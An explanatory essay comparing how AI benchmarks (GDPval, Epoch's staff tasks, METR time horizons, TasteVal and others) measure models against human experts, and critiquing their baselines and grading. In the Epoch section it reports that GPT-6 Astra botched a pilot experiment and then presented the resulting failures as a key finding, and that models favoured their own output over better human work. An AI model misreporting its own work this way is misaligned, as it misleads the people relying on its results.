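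The graders in the original test agreed with each other 71% of the time. If ties are left out, people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 71% isn't much. This disagreement also limits how well any model can score. If one version is always better and each grader independently picks it with the same probability, that probability must be about 82%, because 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A model that did better work on every task would then win only 82% of the comparisons, and one that did worse work on every task would still win 18%. Real graders probably agree more when the difference is large, so a far better model could exceed 82%.

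Patwardhan and colleagues checked the verdicts by showing other experts the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work. In about 29%, the expert judged it unfit for use, including 3% in which the expert called it catastrophic. In most of the rest, the expert thought it was usable but weaker. A loss in GDPval therefore often means that the model's work was only slightly worse, or that another expert would have preferred it.

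Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Experts who distrust or admire AI could have marked that work lower or higher as a result.

Appearance also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, especially their layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A grader can see a crooked slide at once but may never find a wrong figure in a tidy spreadsheet, although clients care about layout too. Graders spent just under two hours on their first look at a task, which is too little time to redo seven hours of work.

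OpenAI also trained a model to grade in the experts' place. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the model 16, which makes the difference larger than it looks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

### Work that an employer would accept

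A comparison shows which of two versions is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested whether models could do its own staff's work well enough to be useful. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It got one attempt per task, with no human help.

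Epoch graded the models' work by the same rubric it would use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't put the models two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, which made its conclusion wrong regardless of the quality of the rest of the work.

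In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

OpenAI's own figures put the two models in the opposite order. IBTimes UK reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, and passed more than twice as often on a set of legal assignments. A developer can choose which results to announce, and Epoch's tasks are a narrow sample from one research organisation with its own house style, so neither result shows which model is better at professional work in general.

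The finding that no model passed any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a tester removes each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Humanity's Last Exam similarly kept only questions that models got wrong. A count of the tasks handed over to models so far would be a better record of progress.

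Hong also found that models preferred their own output to human work that Epoch's staff judged better. This preference isn't always a mistake, but a model that can't recognise a better version is a poor reviewer of its own drafts, which may help explain why the models tended to stick with their first attempts. Test makers also take a risk when they replace human graders with models, since a model may favour work that resembles its own.

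### Writing expert judgement down

Marking by hand is slow, so several companies want programs that mark as experts would. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, where all five authors work, builds such programs. Senior practitioners first explain in interviews how they judge particular AI answers. A small team turns the explanations into written standards, which other experts use to label a set of answers. If they disagree, a senior expert decides, or, for deeper disagreements, a larger group discusses the case and votes if necessary. Engineers then adjust the program until it matches the experts' labels about as well as the experts match each other, or until it stops improving.

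Goldfarb and colleagues give several reasons for relying on experts. A layperson reading medical advice may notice its tone and length, while a doctor will notice whether it recognises an emergency. Two language models may agree that an answer is balanced even when no specialist would. Companies that test their own products have an interest in the results, and regulators often lack the knowledge to write a good test. They argue that research showing simple rules outperform professionals doesn't count against this method, because the method turns expert judgement into explicit rules.

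These are good reasons to prefer experts to the usual alternatives, but the claim that experts are reliable in the relevant fields is weaker. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, and say that intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment arguably meet them. However, Shanteau's 1992 review, which they also cite, listed intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers among the professionals who performed poorly. The written standards may make such people more consistent, but they don't replace the feedback these people lacked while learning.

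The first test of the method covered news reporting. Two experts applied the standards to new answers. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality and 0.72 on neutrality. The automated judge's F1 scores against the experts' consensus were 0.81 and 0.97 for source quality and 0.86 for neutrality. A leading model without the standards did much worse on source quality.

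These results show that the judge can reproduce the consensus, but not that the consensus is right. Suppose the standards give too much credit to famous newspapers and too little to a specialist publication that makes fewer mistakes. Both experts will agree because they follow the standards, and the judge will learn to agree with them. A model that wasn't given the standards would then lose marks for correctly preferring the specialist publication.

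Forum AI could check part of the expert consensus against outside evidence. For source quality, it could take a sample of news reports, wait a year, and count how many needed corrections. If reports from the sources that experts rated highly needed fewer corrections, that would be some reason to trust the ratings. Neutrality is harder to test, because people who disagree about whether a report is fair often disagree about what fairness requires. Expert agreement may be the only thing a test maker can measure in that case, but they can at least report which experts agreed.

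### Timing the experts

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, avoids asking anyone for an opinion of the finished work. It uses mostly software tasks that a program can mark automatically, and expresses a model's ability in terms of how long the tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explain the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which range from a second's work to many hours. The time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt affects less.
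2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. A fitted curve relates the model's success rate to the human times:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task's human time / model's time horizon)^β)

The time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025 and now long out of date, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Models' horizons for an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than for 50%, which would put o3's at roughly 18 to 28 minutes. If o3's 80% horizon is five times shorter, the formula gives it a 36% chance of succeeding at a task that takes people 220 minutes.

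The human times come from more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The professionals averaged about five years of relevant experience. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks and 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. METR's researchers estimated the times for another 21 tasks themselves.

Using only the successful attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose ten people try a task. Five finish in four hours, and the other five give up but would have needed twelve. METR would record four hours, while the geometric mean for all ten would be about seven. A model that succeeds on such tasks half the time would get a time horizon of four hours instead of seven, which would understate its ability. The error would be smaller if the five had given up for reasons unrelated to skill, such as boredom.

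The professionals succeeded in only 51% of attempts at the longer tasks, so a model with a 50% success rate on those tasks is about as reliable as they were, rather than half as reliable. Part of the human failure rate may come from the pass mark. On seven research tasks, METR set it at the average score people reached in about eight hours, so many people would miss it even if they all did competent work.

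Kwa and colleagues respond to doubts about the times by arguing that the trend matters more than any single figure. The time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. If every time were wrong by a factor of ten, models would reach a given horizon only about two years earlier or later, because ten is a little more than three doublings. This is a good answer to an error that affects all tasks equally, but the error from timing only successful attempts is probably larger on long tasks, where more people fail, so it could also distort the trend. If the missing times were mostly slow ones, ability would have grown faster than METR's trend shows.

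The choice of people to time makes an even larger difference. When METR timed repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon of one hour based on the contractors' times would be 3 to 12 minutes based on the maintainers'. Contractors are a fair comparison for someone deciding whether to hire outside help, but not for someone who wants to replace the maintainers.

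Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that METR's trend greatly overstates what models can do in real research. Tasks that a program can mark tend to be tidier than daily work, and OpenAI's internal data showed slower growth between June and October than the trend predicts. Kwa and colleagues had also found that models did worse on untidy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length but improved at a similar rate on both. This evidence came from METR's own tasks and from older models, so Naam may be right about the recent gap, though four months at one company is a short period for judging a trend.

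### Researchers against models

METR's tasks have a pass mark, so a model that passes easily looks the same as one that barely passes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses continuous scores instead. It measures one part of what researchers call taste, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

Each of the eight tasks is an AI research problem, such as choosing data to train a language model. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate AI system writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, so programming skill matters little. The cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one high-end chip or 120 hours have passed. The final score comes from test data that the person or model never sees.

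Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. A model's main result is a multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a score divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

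The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. It would need about 17 hours to do what took the best expert 40, and it cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is probably real but could be small. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse. Its interval includes 1, so it may not have beaten the experts.

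How fast models are improving depends on the measure. Leading models' multipliers had doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing time, compared with every 14 months before. When measured by final score, they doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models seem to have become much faster at reaching good results, without their final scores improving to match. A high multiplier on these tasks may not carry over to the many research problems that lack such quick, clear feedback.

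### What "expert level" depends on

The tests in this section use different people and ask different things of them:

| Test | People | Standard for a model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Work as good as one person's |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Its own employees | Every item on a rubric |
| METR's time horizon | Professionals with about 5 years' experience | Tasks timed by successful attempts |
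| TasteVal | Researchers from leading laboratories | The best attempt at each task |

Epoch's results depended heavily on which people the models were compared with. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, proposes a broader comparison group for tests of general mental abilities, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That may suit tests of memory or attention, but a model could beat nearly everyone in such a sample at reading contracts and still be worse than any lawyer.

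Using the best expert attempt as the baseline raises the standard, and the standard rises further as more experts take part. If the experts are a random sample of their field, the best of two will on average be better than 67% of the field, the best of three better than 75%, and the best of nine better than 90%. TasteVal had about three experts per task, so its baseline probably represents a good expert rather than the best in the field. Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in a sample's highest score is hard to estimate. TasteVal's confidence interval accounts for the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, but apparently not for which experts happened to take part.

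The best attempt at each task can also add up to an expert who doesn't exist. In this invented example, each expert excels at one task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Expert B | 60 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Expert C | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Best attempt at each task | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Model | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The model scores ten points higher overall than any of the three experts, but on every task the best expert attempt beats it, so both "better than each expert" and "below expert level" would be accurate. The experts' averages are the relevant comparison for an employer who can hire only one of the three, while the best attempts are relevant for an employer who can send each job to the right specialist.

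Pay and time also affect the comparison. Experts may stop once a result is good enough if they are paid a flat fee, but may keep going if a high score earns a bonus. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, which makes the human baseline harder to beat. They gave people and models the same computing time, but matching costs instead would have allowed Opus 5.5 about 30 attempts for each human attempt.

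The speedup from using a model depends on whether the measurement includes time spent checking its work. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks 90 times faster than the professionals. If an expert has to review its work and redo the task whenever the result is worse than a person's, the process is only 1.12 times faster than an expert working alone.

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same instructions and tools, but this is hard to do. TasteVal's experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now do so at work. Opus 5.5 therefore beat good researchers working without AI, and researchers using it might have done better than either. GDPval instead favors the human, because the professional whose work sets the standard also wrote the request and knew exactly what it meant.

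Readers can allow for such differences only if the testers report them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues on human baselines for the complaint that companies sometimes call a model "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. McCaslin and colleagues' own checklist is for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but most of it would suit any test with a human baseline. A report should say:

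- who the people were and how the testers recruited them;
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's;
- how the testers got them to perform, which would include pay, time and tools;
- how often the graders agreed, if people did the marking, or how the testers checked the grader against people or other graders, if a model did it.

If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. A checklist like this doesn't guarantee a good baseline, but it would stop a company from citing a win over three hurried contractors as evidence that its model beats experts in general.

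### Measuring beyond the experts

A score based on an outside check can keep rising after a model passes the best expert. In TasteVal, a final score of 1 means that a model matched the best human attempt, and a score of 1.5 means that it improved on a weak starting solution by 50% more than that attempt did. Nobody has to understand why the model's experiments worked, because the results are scored on test data. The computing-time measure is less open-ended because, once a model passes the experts' final score, it counts only how quickly the model got there. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also compare the newest models with an earlier one.

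*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) scores long documents written by models, such as summaries of legal cases, by comparing them with versions that experts wrote. Part of the score is the share of checklist items on which the expert's version contains everything in the model's. A model can therefore lose marks for including an important fact that the expert missed. Such a test can show that a model is well below the experts, but not that it has surpassed them.

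Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit, because testers can replace the human work in each comparison with work by a stronger model. This removes the limit set by the quality of the human work, but human graders would still have to choose between two pieces of work that might both be better than their own. They can often do this, because noticing that a plan ignores a tax rule is easier than writing the plan. They are more likely to fail when the better work breaks with normal practice. Before AlphaGo, a panel of Go professionals would have marked down an early 3-3 invasion, and they reconsidered the move because the program won.

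Testers can reduce the problem by checking the parts of the work they can verify. In the legal test on which Astra beat Fable, a submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented court case, scores zero on the main measure however well it reads. Employers could also track how some work turns out, for example by comparing a financial forecast with the year's results or counting how many of a model's contracts end in disputes. Those outcomes would take time to emerge and depend partly on luck, but they could eventually show that a model's unusual advice was better than the standard advice.

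METR's measure has an outside check, but it still needs people because a task's length is the time a person takes to finish it. If the trend reported by Kwa and colleagues continued, models would reach tasks that take a month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. About half the human attempts at the longer tasks so far have failed. If half the attempts at month-long tasks also failed, each after a full month, it would take about 334 hours of professional work to get each usable completion time.
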